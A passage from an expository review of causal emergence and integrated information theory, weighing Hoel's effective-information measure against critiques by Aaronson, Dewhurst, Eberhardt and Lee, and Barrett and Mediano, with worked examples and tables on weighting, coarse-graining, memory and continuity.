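### IIT's reply

Marshall and colleagues accept that many grains matter to science. For example, neuroscientists need short time steps to study the opening of an ion channel and long ones to study how connections change with learning. The units at local peaks of φs are extrinsic because they matter to someone who observes or manipulates the system from outside. Marshall and colleagues suggest using IIT's methods to identify these units.

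According to IIT, a system's intrinsic units are those of the grain with the highest φs, and only they exist for the system itself. From the system's perspective, these units have no internal structure. If a brain's intrinsic units were minicolumns, its neurons would still be real and still produce the minicolumns' behavior, but nothing in the person's experience would correspond to an individual neuron.

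The extrinsic units differ from the levels of Jansma and Hoel's hierarchy in more than the measure used. A level belongs to the hierarchy if it improves on the finer levels beneath it, but an extrinsic unit must be a local peak, so it also has to score higher than neighboring coarser ones. For the AND gates, merging "only A on" with "only B on" counts as a level in the hierarchy, but it is not a peak of CP, because merging "neither on" as well gives a higher score.

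The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic units makes IIT compatible with a science that uses many scales, but it gives no new reason for exclusion. A critic can accept that neurons and minicolumns are both local peaks and still ask why the lower peak should exist only for outside observers, when its units affect one another whether or not anyone observes them. IIT's answer is again the principle of maximal existence. Hoel calls exclusion perhaps the most controversial of the theory's postulates.

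Choosing a single scale gives IIT a definite prediction, illustrated earlier by the drug that shifts spikes without changing any minicolumn's state. Someone who thinks that several scales are conscious would have to say whether such a drug alters an experience at another scale, and whether the person reporting their experience could notice.

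## The view that the macro advantage lies in the description

Everyone in this dispute agrees that coarse descriptions are useful, but they disagree about why. On the deflationary view, a macro table can be easier to use than a micro table, or better suited to a particular question, but the system contains no extra causation for it to describe.

### What a reductionist can accept

In 2017, Aaronson told a journalist that he could find little in Hoel's theory that "the world's most orthodox reductionist" would dispute. In his view, a reductionist can explain why air travel has got worse in terms of economics rather than quarks, and can say that a man scratched his nose because it itched while still believing that physical laws govern every particle in the nose. He regards the question of why any physical process comes with experience as a separate debate.

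In the same Quanta Magazine article, the information theorist Simon DeDeo said that desires and beliefs are real causes and that a finer description would leave them out. Aaronson read Hoel's mathematics to see whether the micro description does leave something out.

### The eight-state system with matched weights

In the eight-state system, where states 1 to 7 lead to one another at random and state 8 leads only to itself, EI is 0.54 bits at the micro level and 1 bit after states 1 to 7 are grouped together. But the two figures come from different experiments. At the micro level, the researcher sets each state an eighth of the time. At the macro level, the researcher sets the two groups equally often, so state 8 is set half the time and each of the other states 1/14 of the time.

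Aaronson argues that this difference in weighting produces the whole gain. To test the claim, a researcher can use the macro weights at the micro level too. States 1 to 7 still lead to any given one of those seven with a probability of 1/7, but the average probability of that next state is now 1/14:

- each of states 1 to 7: log₂[(1/7) / (1/14)] = 1 bit
- state 8: log₂[1 / (1/2)] = 1 bit

The micro level therefore carries exactly 1 bit, the same as the macro level. The two levels also match if the researcher sets all eight states equally often and then groups them. The first group then gets 7/8 of the weight, and the macro level carries only 0.54 bits, the same as the micro level.

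The pair of noisy AND gates, grouped into one unit that is on only when both gates are on, fares worse:

| How often each state is set | Micro (bits) | Macro (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-state system, micro states equally often | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Eight-state system, macro states equally often | 1 | 1 |
| AND gates, micro states equally often | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| AND gates, macro states equally often | 0.88 | 0.75 |

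The original comparison for the AND gates is between a micro value of 0.71 and a macro value of 0.75. When the weights are matched, the micro level carries more information under either weighting.

This result is general. According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else. Grouping is a kind of processing, because anyone who knows the micro state can work out the macro state. If X and X′ are the current and next micro states, and Y and Y′ are the corresponding macro states, then:

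- I(Y ; Y′) ≤ I(X ; X′)

Here I is mutual information, or how much knowing one variable reveals about the other. For every coarse-graining, dividing each macro state's weight equally among its micro states gives a matching set of micro weights. With those weights, no grouping can carry more information than the micro level.

Hoel's comparison with error-correcting codes fits this result. A code changes which signals the sender uses and how often, but does not change the channel. In the same way, a macro description changes which interventions the researcher performs. A researcher using the micro table could choose the same interventions.

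### Better explanations or new causal powers

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, asks whether EI measures causation. Hoel relies on an interventionist account, under which one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known version to explain how scientists use causal claims. Dewhurst argues that such an account can show that macro descriptions give better causal explanations, but not that macro states have causal powers of their own.

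Dewhurst also argues that any macro intervention is a micro intervention too. Heating a room, for example, changes how its molecules move. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes something besides its target. If grouping revealed additional causal power, he says, there should be a corresponding addition at the micro level, which has undergone the same intervention.

This second argument is weaker than the first. Heating a room necessarily changes its molecules, but that doesn't mean temperature causes nothing. Dewhurst acknowledges that philosophers still debate how far the objection applies.

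Hoel accepts that macro scales reduce to micro ones but maintains that their gains in causal strength do not. The second claim seems to add nothing, because the macro table and its score both follow from the micro table and a choice of grouping. Someone with only the micro table could calculate the gain without learning anything new about the system.

Dewhurst proposes that emergent scales are what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns. A pattern is real, roughly, if it supports predictions and encodes some structure more efficiently than a list of every detail. Whether a grouping does this is an objective matter, so a macro scale can be more than a convenience. But Dewhurst denies that it has greater causal power, since "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". He concedes to Hoel that if causation consists of nothing more than such patterns, then better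 patterns might be all that anyone could want from causal emergence.

### Groupings that hide differences

Maximising EI can go wrong even as a method of description. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue in *Causal Emergence* that it permits ambiguous interventions, in which setting a macro variable to one value can have quite different effects depending on how someone sets it.

*Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* illustrates the problem with cholesterol. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Suppose people with high LDL and low HDL have a 30 per cent risk, people with low LDL and high HDL have a 5 per cent risk, and both groups have the same total cholesterol. Hoel's method would set total cholesterol to that value by using the two combinations equally often, which gives a risk of 17.5 per cent, the wrong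 figure for both groups. The paper adds that better data would not help, because the ambiguity remains even without random error or hidden common causes.

In the published peer review of Eberhardt and Lee's paper, one reviewer argued that combining opposite effects weakens the measured causal power, so maximising EI should tend to avoid such groupings. This is fair for cholesterol, but EI can still favour an ambiguous grouping if the ambiguity affects only a few of the merged states.

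In Aaronson's version of the eight-state system, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. Suppose that state 1 instead leads to state 8 half the time. The grouping with the highest EI still merges states 1 to 7, with 0.81 bits against 0.57 for the micro level. In the macro table, the merged group has a 7 per cent chance of moving to state 8, but the real chance is 50 per cent from state 1 and zero from states 2 to 7.

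Eberhardt and Lee also object that grouping states and skipping time steps can give different results depending on which is done first, as the same example shows. If a researcher groups the states and then applies the macro table twice, the merged group has a 14 per cent chance of reaching state 8 within two steps. Following the micro states for two steps and then grouping them gives a 54 per cent chance. The results differ because the system is always in state 1 or state 8 after one step, but the macro table is calculated as if a system still in the merged group were equally likely to be in any of states 1 to 7.

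In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee attribute both problems to Hoel's averaging and to a distribution of interventions that does not come from the system itself. Hoel's later theory avoids the second problem by discarding groupings whose behaviour is inconsistent with the micro level. Here, that would exclude the grouping with the highest EI, so causal strength alone would no longer be enough to choose a scale.

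### Whether each scale should have its own weights

Hoel's main reply to Aaronson is that scientists should test each scale on its own terms. If macro weights had to follow from micro weights, someone measuring how well a light switch controls a bulb would have to weight each position by the number of atomic arrangements that produce it, which no electrician does. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* also uses a light switch to illustrate a drawback of using observed frequencies instead: the switch's causal power over the bulb would depend on how often the people in the house used it.

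*A primer on causal emergence* defends equal weights by comparison with an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns visitors to different versions of a web page. The company splits visitors equally among the versions, as in the randomised trial to which Hoel compared his method. Many researchers still weight states equally. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, set all states equally often and point out that EI then depends only on the system's causal mechanism.

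These arguments are good reasons to intervene, but they do not justify comparing two scales under different weights. A company that showed version A to 90 per cent of visitors, chosen at random, would still learn how each version performs. Equal groups usually make the estimates more precise, but they don't change the effects themselves. Weights matter only when a researcher averages the effects into a single score, and an A/B test provides no rule for how to average them.

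The light-switch example also does not fully address Aaronson's demand for weights that are compatible across scales, which need not be equal at the micro level. An electrician can turn the switch on and off equally often and use whatever atomic weights follow from that choice. The macro description is then usable, but it carries no more information than the atomic one.

Hoel also replies that a system's surroundings might naturally set its macro states equally often. Aaronson answers that the surroundings could produce many other weightings too. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* also reports the criticism that there is no empirical reason to prefer equal weights to any others.

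A reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper offers the best defence of equal weights, though it is a more limited one. EI might be suitable for studying what a mechanism could do under intervention, but not what a system actually does. Equal weighting would then be a reasonable convention for one kind of question, but the macro gain would still depend on that convention.

### Gains that survive matched weights

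Hoel also argues that his revised theory, Causal Emergence 2.0, no longer depends on the disputed weights. For the system with two groups of four states, he uses observed frequencies at both scales, and the macro weights match those obtained by grouping the micro weights. CP still rises from 0.33 to 1.

The data-processing inequality holds here too, because both scales carry 1 bit. CP rises because it divides that bit by the number of bits needed to label the system's states:

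- micro CP = 1 / log₂ 8 = 0.33
- macro CP = 1 / log₂ 2 = 1

The macro description makes fewer distinctions, and all of them matter to what happens next. This advantage is real and doesn't depend on changing the weights. But it is an advantage in efficiency, which Dewhurst would expect of a real pattern.

Comolatti and Hoel found macro gains with other measures too, which supports a similar conclusion. Average EI shows no gain at observed frequencies, but they point out that an individual transition can still carry more information at the macro scale. The inequality allows this because it limits only the average. The agreement among measures shows that the macro gain isn't specific to EI, but a reductionist can accept all of these results.

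### Causes no more specific than necessary

Another argument for macro causes uses no measure of information. In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color is enough to produce the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Yablo concluded that redness is the better candidate for the cause because it is proportional to the effect, meaning that it is specific enough to produce the effect but no more specific than necessary.

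Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a related argument in 2009. On their account, a cause must make a difference, meaning that the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose a person reaches for a glass because of an intention that many different patterns of neural firing could realise. If the actual pattern had not occurred, a similar one would probably have realised the same intention and the person would still have reached, so the intention made the difference rather than the exact pattern. List and Menzies argue that in such cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which reverses Kim's argument.

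Hoel's thermostat example relies on the same idea. The exact positions and speeds of the air molecules are enough to determine a reading of 20°C, but the reading required the temperature rather than that exact arrangement, since countless other arrangements would have given the same reading.

In the original eight-state system, proportionality favours the macro cause without any choice of weights. If the system was in state 3 and is now in one of states 1 to 7, it is there because it was already in that group. Starting from state 5 would have made no difference. Proportionality also counts against total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, because total cholesterol is not specific enough to determine the risk.

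This is the best of the replies, because it bases the macro cause's advantage on what would have happened otherwise. It still doesn't select a scale for a whole system, because the right level of detail depends on the effect in question. In Hoel's uneven version of the eight-state system, state 1 never leads to state 6, but some other members of its group do. The group is the right cause of the system staying in states 1 to 7, but it is too coarse to explain why the system did or did not enter state 6. A brain has many effects, from the release of a single molecule to a spoken sentence, and proportionality could assign them causes at many scales.

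### When the best scale depends on the experimenter

Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, extend EI to systems that vary continuously. They argue that the best description depends on the experimenter's "intervention capabilities", meaning which changes the experimenter can make and how precisely.

Chvykov and Hoel's first example is a dimmer switch. A user can neither set the dial nor measure the brightness exactly. If both errors are small, the dial has many distinguishable settings. Their approximate formula gives about 2.5 bits for a dimmer whose brightness rises evenly as the dial turns, when each error is 3 per cent of the full range. At errors of roughly 9 per cent, the dimmer carries about 1 bit, no more than a two-position switch. With still larger errors, the two-position switch carries more information, because the dimmer's intermediate settings are too unreliable to be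 worth using.

The best description also depends on who measures the effect. If the error in measuring brightness is the same everywhere, a dimmer whose brightness rises evenly as the dial turns has the highest EI. But human eyes respond to relative changes in brightness, so the same absolute change is harder to see in a bright light. The best dimmer for a human observer is therefore one whose brightness rises roughly exponentially.

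Chvykov and Hoel present this as a way to reconcile the view that simple models are objective features of nature with the view that they are products of how people interact with it. Once someone specifies the available interventions and the errors, the best description is a matter of fact. Before that, neither the simplest description nor the most fundamental one is best in general.

On this view, the answer depends in a sense on the observer, but once the observer is specified, it is a matter of fact rather than opinion. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* reaches a similar position from a more abstract starting point. In its framework, whether a system shows emergence depends on the grouping and on the property that someone wants to improve. Choosing the best grouping reduces this dependence only after someone has fixed the property and the permitted groupings, and even then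 several groupings may tie for best.

That is enough for engineering, because an engineer knows which controls are available. But a brain's experience presumably doesn't depend on which interventions a neuroscientist can perform. A theorist could instead consider the interventions that parts of the brain perform on one another, since those need no outside observer. Neurons don't put one another into every state equally often, however, so this proposal would remove the usual reason for weighting all states equally.

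### What carries over to integrated information

IIT's φs weights states equally at each grain, so Aaronson's question applies to it too. His mathematical argument does not transfer directly, because φs is not mutual information and the data-processing inequality does not limit it. Aaronson called equal weighting "the key to everything" in causal emergence, but he thought it did no serious harm to Φ.

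The earlier examples bear this out. If a researcher imposes macro states only as often as equally weighted micro states would produce them, the macro units still win (all values in ibits):

| System and formula | Best micro system | Macro, equal macro weights | Macro, matched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gates, 2023 formula | 0.005 | 0.788 | 0.357 |
| AND gates, revised formula | 0.005 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
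| Four-unit square, 2023 formula | 0.044 | 1.004 | 0.551 |

For the square, the matched weights also apply to the random signals that replace cut connections. The macro advantage remains because it comes mainly from which connections the researcher cuts. Matched weights could still change which scale has the higher φs when the two values are close, since they lower φs by more than half in the first case.

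Aaronson's broader demand is that a comparison should hold everything constant except the grain. This counts against φs, because moving to a macro grain changes both the weights and the cuts. Proponents of IIT have a reason for not cutting inside macro units, but a critic can still reply, as Aaronson did about EI, that the two scores come from different tests.

The ambiguity that Eberhardt and Lee identify remains in full. Under the revised formula, the winning macro unit for the AND gates is on when at least one gate is on. Its macro table gives "on" a 60 per cent chance of leading to "off", but the actual chance is 89 per cent if one gate is on and 0.25 per cent if both are. The 60 per cent comes from IIT's convention of setting the gates to each micro state that counts as "on" equally often. IIT does not exclude such units for being inconsistent with the micro level.

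Hoel suggests that IIT can justify equal weighting as part of describing a system from its own perspective, but adds that this justification works only for someone who already accepts IIT's postulates and its analysis of consciousness. The macro advantage in φs is therefore not independent evidence for those postulates.

Dewhurst expects much of his criticism to apply to integrated information as well, because it too relies on coarse-graining. The criticism is more damaging to IIT. If macro scales offer better explanations but no new causal powers, a theory of causal emergence is still useful, since better explanations are valuable to science. That conclusion is incompatible with IIT, because IIT identifies an experience with the causal powers of its substrate at one grain, and a person's experience does not change when someone finds a more informative way to describe their brain.

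## Whether the winning scale is defined for real physical systems

The worked examples so far all start from a small table of transition probabilities that someone wrote down, but brains have no ready-made table. Even if IIT is right that consciousness occurs at the grain with the highest φs, a brain might have no such grain, either because φs has no definite value at some grains or because no value is the highest.

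In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) questioned whether integrated information is defined for real physical systems, setting aside the familiar complaint that it is hard to measure. IIT treats integrated information as a fundamental quantity, like mass or charge, so they argued that it must have a value for every physical system and that only one formula for it should fit the theory's axioms.

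One of their three objections has since become much weaker. The 2014 version of IIT relied on distances between a system's states. For on/off units, a researcher can count the units that differ. For units with more levels, the distance depends on the formula. If two such units each change by one level, standard formulas give distances of 2, 1.41 or 1, and the axioms do not favour any of them. The current φs compares probabilities and needs no distances. However, the 2026 revision of φs changed the winning description of two AND gates, which suggests that IIT still lacks the unique formula it needs.

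The other two objections concern memory and continuity.

### Descriptions with memory

IIT's formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state. These probabilities are enough if the system is memoryless, or Markovian, meaning that knowing its past as well as its present state doesn't improve predictions.

A coarse description of a system can have memory even when the fine description does not. Suppose a system cycles through three states in the order 1, 2, 3, and we group states 1 and 2 into a macro state G and call state 3 H. The macro sequence is then G, G, H, G, G, H. What follows G depends on the macro state before it. If the system was just in H, it is now in state 1 and will stay in G for another step, but if it was already in G, it is now in state 2 and will move to H next.

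The probability that G leads to H therefore has no single value until someone specifies how often the system is in state 1 and how often in state 2. Barrett and Mediano argue that, because IIT compares all grains, a single grain with memory leaves the maximum undefined.

Changing the time step can remove the memory. If each macro step lasts three micro steps, G always leads to G and H to H. Barrett and colleagues point out that real systems generally have some grains with memory and some without. The grains that neuroscientists typically use to model brains have memory. Barrett and Mediano cite evidence of it in scalp recordings and ion channel currents.

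### Whether an averaging rule answers the objection

The framework of Marshall and colleagues does assign a value in such cases. Its rule is to set matching micro states equally often, so the researcher uses states 1 and 2 half the time each, and G leads to H with a probability of one half. The same rule gives every grain a definite table, as long as the micro system is finite and memoryless.

One half is the right answer for a particular experiment. Someone who repeatedly puts the system into state 1 or state 2 at random will see it leave G at the next step in half the trials. But the resulting table describes the grouped system badly when it runs on its own:

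| Length of a stay in G | According to the macro table | In the actual system |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 50 per cent of stays | never |
| Two steps | 25 per cent of stays | always |
| Three steps or more | 25 per cent of stays | never |

The table gets the average length right, at two steps, but turns a perfectly regular pattern into a series of coin tosses.

Proponents of IIT can reply that a TPM describes what follows an intervention, so it need not predict an undisturbed sequence. But they also hold that, from a complex's own perspective, its units have no internal structure. In this example, what G does next depends entirely on its internal structure. If an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects among macro units, the macro TPM ought to capture what those units do.

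The difficulty is deciding which states to weight equally. The critics do not object to equal weights themselves. Albantakis and colleagues defend them by arguing that observed frequencies would bring in an outside observer's perspective, and Barrett and Mediano agree that any other weighting would be arbitrary.

Suppose we discover with a better instrument that state 2 is two states, 2a and 2b. State 1 leads to either with equal chance, and both lead to state 3. The macro sequence is still G, G, H. But G now contains three micro states, two of which lead to H, so the averaging rule raises the probability of leaving G from one half to two-thirds. Leaving aside whether these states could form a valid macro unit, the unit's φs while in G would rise from about 0.28 to 0.44 ibits under the 2023 formula. Its φs therefore depends on how many micro states we distinguish, even if the extra ones don't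 change the unit's behavior.

The framework therefore settles the objection by convention. The convention is consistent, and it allows φs to be defined at grains with memory in small model systems that have a complete micro table. Nobody has such a table for a brain. A neuroscientist who starts from recordings of neurons already has a description with memory, and cannot apply the averaging rule without knowing the underlying micro states.

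### Adding the past or the future

Barrett and Mediano considered extending the analysis over an indefinitely long history, giving equal weight to all past states. This fails for some systems that never settle into stable long-run frequencies. Their example is a random walk, a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal chance. A macro unit is on whenever the number is above some threshold.

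The chance that this unit turns off at the next step depends on how far the number is above the threshold. If a researcher allows only the first *N* values above the threshold and weights them equally, the chance is 1/(2*N*), which is 5 per cent when *N* is 10 and 0.05 per cent when *N* is 1,000. Longer histories allow larger numbers, so *N* has no natural upper limit. As *N* grows, the chance approaches zero, although an actual random walk always comes back down eventually.

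Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, restated IIT in a more general form, partly to free it from the assumptions that Barrett and Mediano had identified. According to Barrett and colleagues, Kleiner and Tull suggest that for systems with memory, IIT should consider entire future trajectories as well as the next state.

Barrett and colleagues reply that this does not fix the calculation of integration. IIT tests what one part of a system does without information from another by replacing the other part's present state with a random one. If the system has memory, the first part's next state may also depend on the second part's earlier states, which a random present state does not specify. The reply is convincing because including more of the system's future does not provide the missing information about those earlier states.

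Barrett and colleagues suspect that the only general solution is to calculate consciousness from the structure of a system's present state alone. They add that causal mechanisms would still matter, since it takes complex mechanisms to produce complex states. This would change IIT considerably. In the current theory, an inactive neuron can contribute to an experience because of what it could do, but a formula based only on the present state could count that neuron only for some other reason.

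### Continuous quantities and fields

Equal weighting also fails for continuous quantities without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which has no precise maximum or minimum. Spreading equal weight over an infinite range would give every finite part of it a probability of zero.

A researcher could divide the voltage into a finite number of bands, but would need a principled way to choose them. Hard limits alone would not solve this problem, because the researcher would still have to choose whether to weight all values of the voltage equally or all values of, say, its square. For example, if a quantity runs from 0 to 1, weighting all its values equally puts the quantity below one half in 50 per cent of trials, while weighting all values of its square equally puts the quantity below one half in only 25 per cent.

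Finer bands also create more states, and a winning grain exists only if φs eventually stops rising. Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether integrated information stays bounded as the number of states grows. The formulas alone do not guarantee that it does. When *n* noiseless AND gates each receive input from all *n* gates and every gate is on, the 2023 formula gives them a φs of *n*(*n* − 1), or 90 ibits for 10 gates and 9,900 for 100. The revised formula gives these gates a φs of zero because they are deterministic. It also limits φs much more tightly in general, but the limit still grows with system size, from 2 ibits for 8 units to 4 for 64 and 10 for 10,240.

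These figures concern larger systems rather than finer descriptions of the same one, so they do not show that φs would rise without limit in a brain. Similar caution applies to *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (Aguilera and Di Paolo, 2018), which studied networks of on/off units of the kind physicists use to model magnets. At critical points, where a network is on the verge of changing its overall behaviour, integrated information grew without limit as units were added. The paper used a simplified measure that counts only effects and is based on the 2014 version of IIT.

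When there is no maximum, Kleiner and Tull's formalism selects an empty system. The calculation then always returns an answer, but a brain whose integrated information kept rising at finer grains would have no conscious part under this rule. Barrett and Mediano mention another possibility, based on Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, a measure from the study of dynamical systems. This entropy is the least upper bound over all grains, and it exists for every system with stable long-run behaviour. But an upper bound can exist even if no grain reaches it, and IIT needs an actual winning grain because the grain helps determine what the experience is like.

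The problem is worse if nature is continuous. General relativity, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics all describe fields that vary continuously in space and time. None of them includes a smallest on/off unit from which to start IIT's calculation.

Barrett has proposed replacing the units with fields. In a brain, the conscious entity would be a configuration of the electromagnetic field, and neurons would make complex configurations possible. Barrett and Mediano note that a formula for the information intrinsic to a field would make it unnecessary to compare grains. The exclusion postulate would then have no role in choosing a scale, but no such formula exists yet.

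According to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, Tononi and Koch conceded that IIT's quantities would tend to infinity for continuous fields, but said that spacetime may not be continuous at a fundamental level. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* questions what a scale of around 10⁻³⁵ metres, where continuity might end, has to do with experience. Tononi and Koch need only a finest level of description, and experience need not occur at that level. But whether IIT gives an answer for a brain would then depend on whether spacetime is continuous, which is an open question about a scale some thirty orders of magnitude smaller than a neuron.

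### The finest units anyone can manipulate

IIT can avoid starting from fields because its micro units are only the finest units that anyone can observe and manipulate. Marshall and colleagues see no need for anything more basic, such as mass or charge. On this view, a voltage specified to infinitely many decimal places has no physical significance if no one could ever set or detect it.

This definition of micro units could depend on the experimenter. If it refers to what today's laboratories can manipulate, the micro grain changes whenever instruments improve. The example of states 2a and 2b shows that discovering finer states can change a macro unit's φs without any change in its behaviour. A new instrument could then change which grain wins, and therefore what a person is experiencing according to IIT. Chvykov and Hoel accept a similar dependence on the experimenter for causal descriptions,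 but making experience depend on the experimenter would contradict IIT's claim that experience exists independently of any observer.

The definition could instead refer to what is possible in principle with any instrument. Albantakis and colleagues seem to mean this when they write that a researcher would "ideally" start from the smallest units that can be observed and manipulated. On this reading, the definition no longer depends on the experimenter, but it assumes that smallest units exist, which would be false if every manipulation could be made finer. The operational definition therefore still depends on the question about physics that Tononi and Koch left open.

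### An extension to quantum systems

Some quantum systems have a finite number of distinguishable states, which makes them a more natural starting point for IIT than continuous fields. The simplest is the qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. In *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, Zanardi, Tomka and Venuti (2018) adapted IIT to finite quantum systems. They noted that other versions were possible and that they were not trying to explain consciousness.

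In *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism*, Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) wanted a version of IIT's formula that would allow comparisons between quantum and ordinary descriptions. Unlike the 2018 version, their formula agrees with IIT's usual one whenever a quantum system behaves like an ordinary reversible circuit. They tested it on a CNOT gate, which flips one bit if another bit is on.

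The extension is still far from selecting a scale. It measures the integrated information of mechanisms within a system, but not φs, and it applies only to finite-dimensional systems. Its results also depend on how a researcher divides a quantum system into parts, so the choice of units remains a problem.

Measurement also causes a problem, because infinitely many earlier states could have led to the observed outcome, and Albantakis, Prentner and Durham know of no method for assigning probabilities to them. They suggest that quantum systems might specify very little about their causes, which could allow a macro grain to win. But this depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. Their suggestion may hold if measurement makes a quantum state collapse at random, and may fail if hidden variables determine the outcome.

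Nobody has yet shown how to get from the quantum description of a neuron to the kind of macro table that IIT uses. Quantum gates are reversible, meaning their inputs can be recovered from their outputs, but an AND gate is irreversible because an output of "off" could have come from any of three inputs. Building an AND gate from quantum gates therefore requires extra qubits that preserve the missing information. Ignoring these qubits in the analysis would mean adopting an outside observer's view of which parts matter.

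In *Reply to Rourk* (2023), the same three researchers say that IIT's use of discrete units and time steps reflects the theory's commitment to explaining everything through what can be manipulated and observed, and is not just a simplification. They accept that researchers would have to convert continuous physical and biological processes into discrete ones before applying IIT, but give no rule for choosing among the possible conversions.

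### What cannot be computed and what does not exist

Suppose that nature does supply a finite set of memoryless micro units. Finding the winning grain would still require an enormous search. If a macro unit has *n* constituents and its state depends on τ time steps, the constituents can go through 2^(τ*n*) different sequences. Each sequence can count as either "on" or "off". Leaving out the two definitions under which the unit never changes state, the number of possible definitions is:

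- 2^(2^(τ*n*)) − 2

| Constituents | Time steps | Ways to define one macro unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 254 |
| 4 | 1 | 65,534 |
| 3 | 2 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 2 | about 10⁷⁷ |

These figures cover a single macro unit with fixed constituents. A full search also requires calculating φs for every division of the system into units at every length of time step. Barrett and Mediano note that the time needed to compute the 2014 measure for even one grain grows faster than exponentially with the number of components.

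Building macro units in stages reduces the number of possible definitions. If four constituents first form two pairs, there are 14 ways to define each pair and 14 ways to combine them, which gives 2,744 possibilities instead of 65,534. But a researcher cannot assume that the pairs are the right intermediate units, because IIT requires comparing them with the alternatives, including building the macro unit directly from all four constituents.

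A physical system could have a grain with the highest integrated information even if the search is too large for any observer to find it, as Barrett and Mediano accept. Similarly, the 10⁷⁷th digit of pi is a definite number, although no computer could calculate all the digits leading up to it. Barrett and Mediano's objections about memory and continuity are different because they concern whether there is a definite value to find.

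Time steps complicate this distinction because IIT sets no upper limit on their length. Even two micro units therefore have infinitely many candidate grains, and an infinite set of values may have no maximum. In a noisy system, predictions from the present state usually get worse further into the future, so very long steps would probably score poorly. This gives some reason to expect a maximum in such systems, but a proof would also have to cover macro states defined over long sequences.

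Proponents of IIT acknowledge limits on what the theory can do in practice. In their 2023 account of IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues say that a practical causal model will be neither complete nor made of the smallest units. Marshall and colleagues say that nobody can identify intrinsic units from full knowledge of the micro table. They write that the theory's principles can at most provide "heuristic guidance" towards candidate units, and that even this requires many assumptions and approximations. They also treat the table as fixed for convenience, although they expect a real system's table to change at every update.

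### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues object to calling the available measures approximations of integrated information. An approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on how far off it could be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates the path of a rocket because physicists can calculate how much its result could differ from that of general relativity. A country's gross domestic product is only a proxy for its standard of living, because the two are related but no formula connects them.

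By this standard, the measures researchers have applied to brains, including the response to magnetic pulses described earlier, are proxies. Some studies of small logic-gate networks have related that response to an earlier version of Φ, but Barrett and colleagues argue that no such link is possible for a realistic model of a whole brain while Φ remains undefined for such a model.

A proxy for integrated information can help detect consciousness even if it can't compare scales. To find the winning grain, it would have to rank neurons, minicolumns and larger groups in the same order as φs. Barrett and colleagues report that several proxies often move in opposite directions when researchers change the same parameter of a simple model. Two such proxies could give different winning grains for the same brain, and researchers would have no value of φs to check them against.

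## What is known about the relevant scale in brains

Nobody can calculate φs for a brain, so nobody knows which grain has the highest φs. IIT still makes a prediction about grain that experiments could in principle test. Researchers have also calculated related measures at several scales in recordings from flies, mice and people.

### Changes that should go unfelt

Marshall and colleagues predict that an experience changes only when an intrinsic unit, meaning a unit at the grain with the highest φs, switches between its two states at its own time step. This prediction covers changes in how fast neurons fire as well as changes in spike timing, such as those caused by the drug in the earlier example.

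If the units are minicolumns, and a minicolumn is on when its neurons produce more than ten spikes in 30 milliseconds, then an increase from 12 spikes to 40 would not change the experience. An increase from 10 to 11 would change it, because it would turn the minicolumn on.

If units have only two states, it is harder to explain how sensations vary in strength. Many sensory neurons fire faster as a light gets brighter, and the light seems to brighten gradually. A two-state unit can only be on or off, so IIT has to attribute the brighter sensation to a different pattern of units, perhaps one with more of them on.

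The prediction applies only while the units' states stay the same. Extra spikes in one minicolumn could change the state of a neighbouring minicolumn 30 milliseconds later, and the experience would change then.

### Where the figure of 30 milliseconds comes from

Marshall and colleagues offer minicolumns that update about every 30 milliseconds as a hypothetical example, and do not calculate φs for real minicolumns. They chose 30 milliseconds to match estimates of the shortest gap that people can perceive, citing White (2018), *Is Conscious Perception a Series of Discrete Temporal Frames?* When the gap is shorter, two successive stimuli seem simultaneous, and a changing stimulus seems static.

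These limits are indirect evidence about the units of experience. Some of the blurring happens in the eye, before any signal reaches the cortex. The flicker rate at which a light starts to look steady also depends on the light's size and intensity and on the demands on the viewer's attention, as Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) point out in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*. If the time step is fixed, something else must explain why the limit varies.

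### Time steps in the fly brain

Leung and Tsuchiya looked for the best time step in recordings from 13 fruit flies, both awake and under anaesthesia. Electrodes at 15 places across each fly's brain recorded local field potentials, which are voltages that many nearby neurons produce together. The researchers counted a channel as on when its voltage was above its median and off when it was below. They then calculated Φ for every pair of channels, using the definition from the 2014 version of IIT, which differs from the current φs. They used pairs because larger groups would have taken too long to analyse at every time step.

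They lengthened the time step in two ways. One was to test how a pair's current state predicts its state several milliseconds later. The other was to average the voltage over longer windows and test how each window predicts the next. Averaging is closer to how IIT builds macro units, because it changes what counts as a state as well as the gap between states.

Both methods worked on simulated channels that influenced each other after a delay of 10 steps. Φ was highest at 10 steps, even when the delay varied between 9 and 11 steps or when the analysis left out one of three interacting channels. The flies gave a less clear answer:

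| How the time step was lengthened | Φ as the time step gets longer | Ratio of waking Φ to anaesthetised Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Looking further ahead | falls | peaks at about 5 milliseconds |
| Averaging over longer windows | rises | highest at 1–2 milliseconds |

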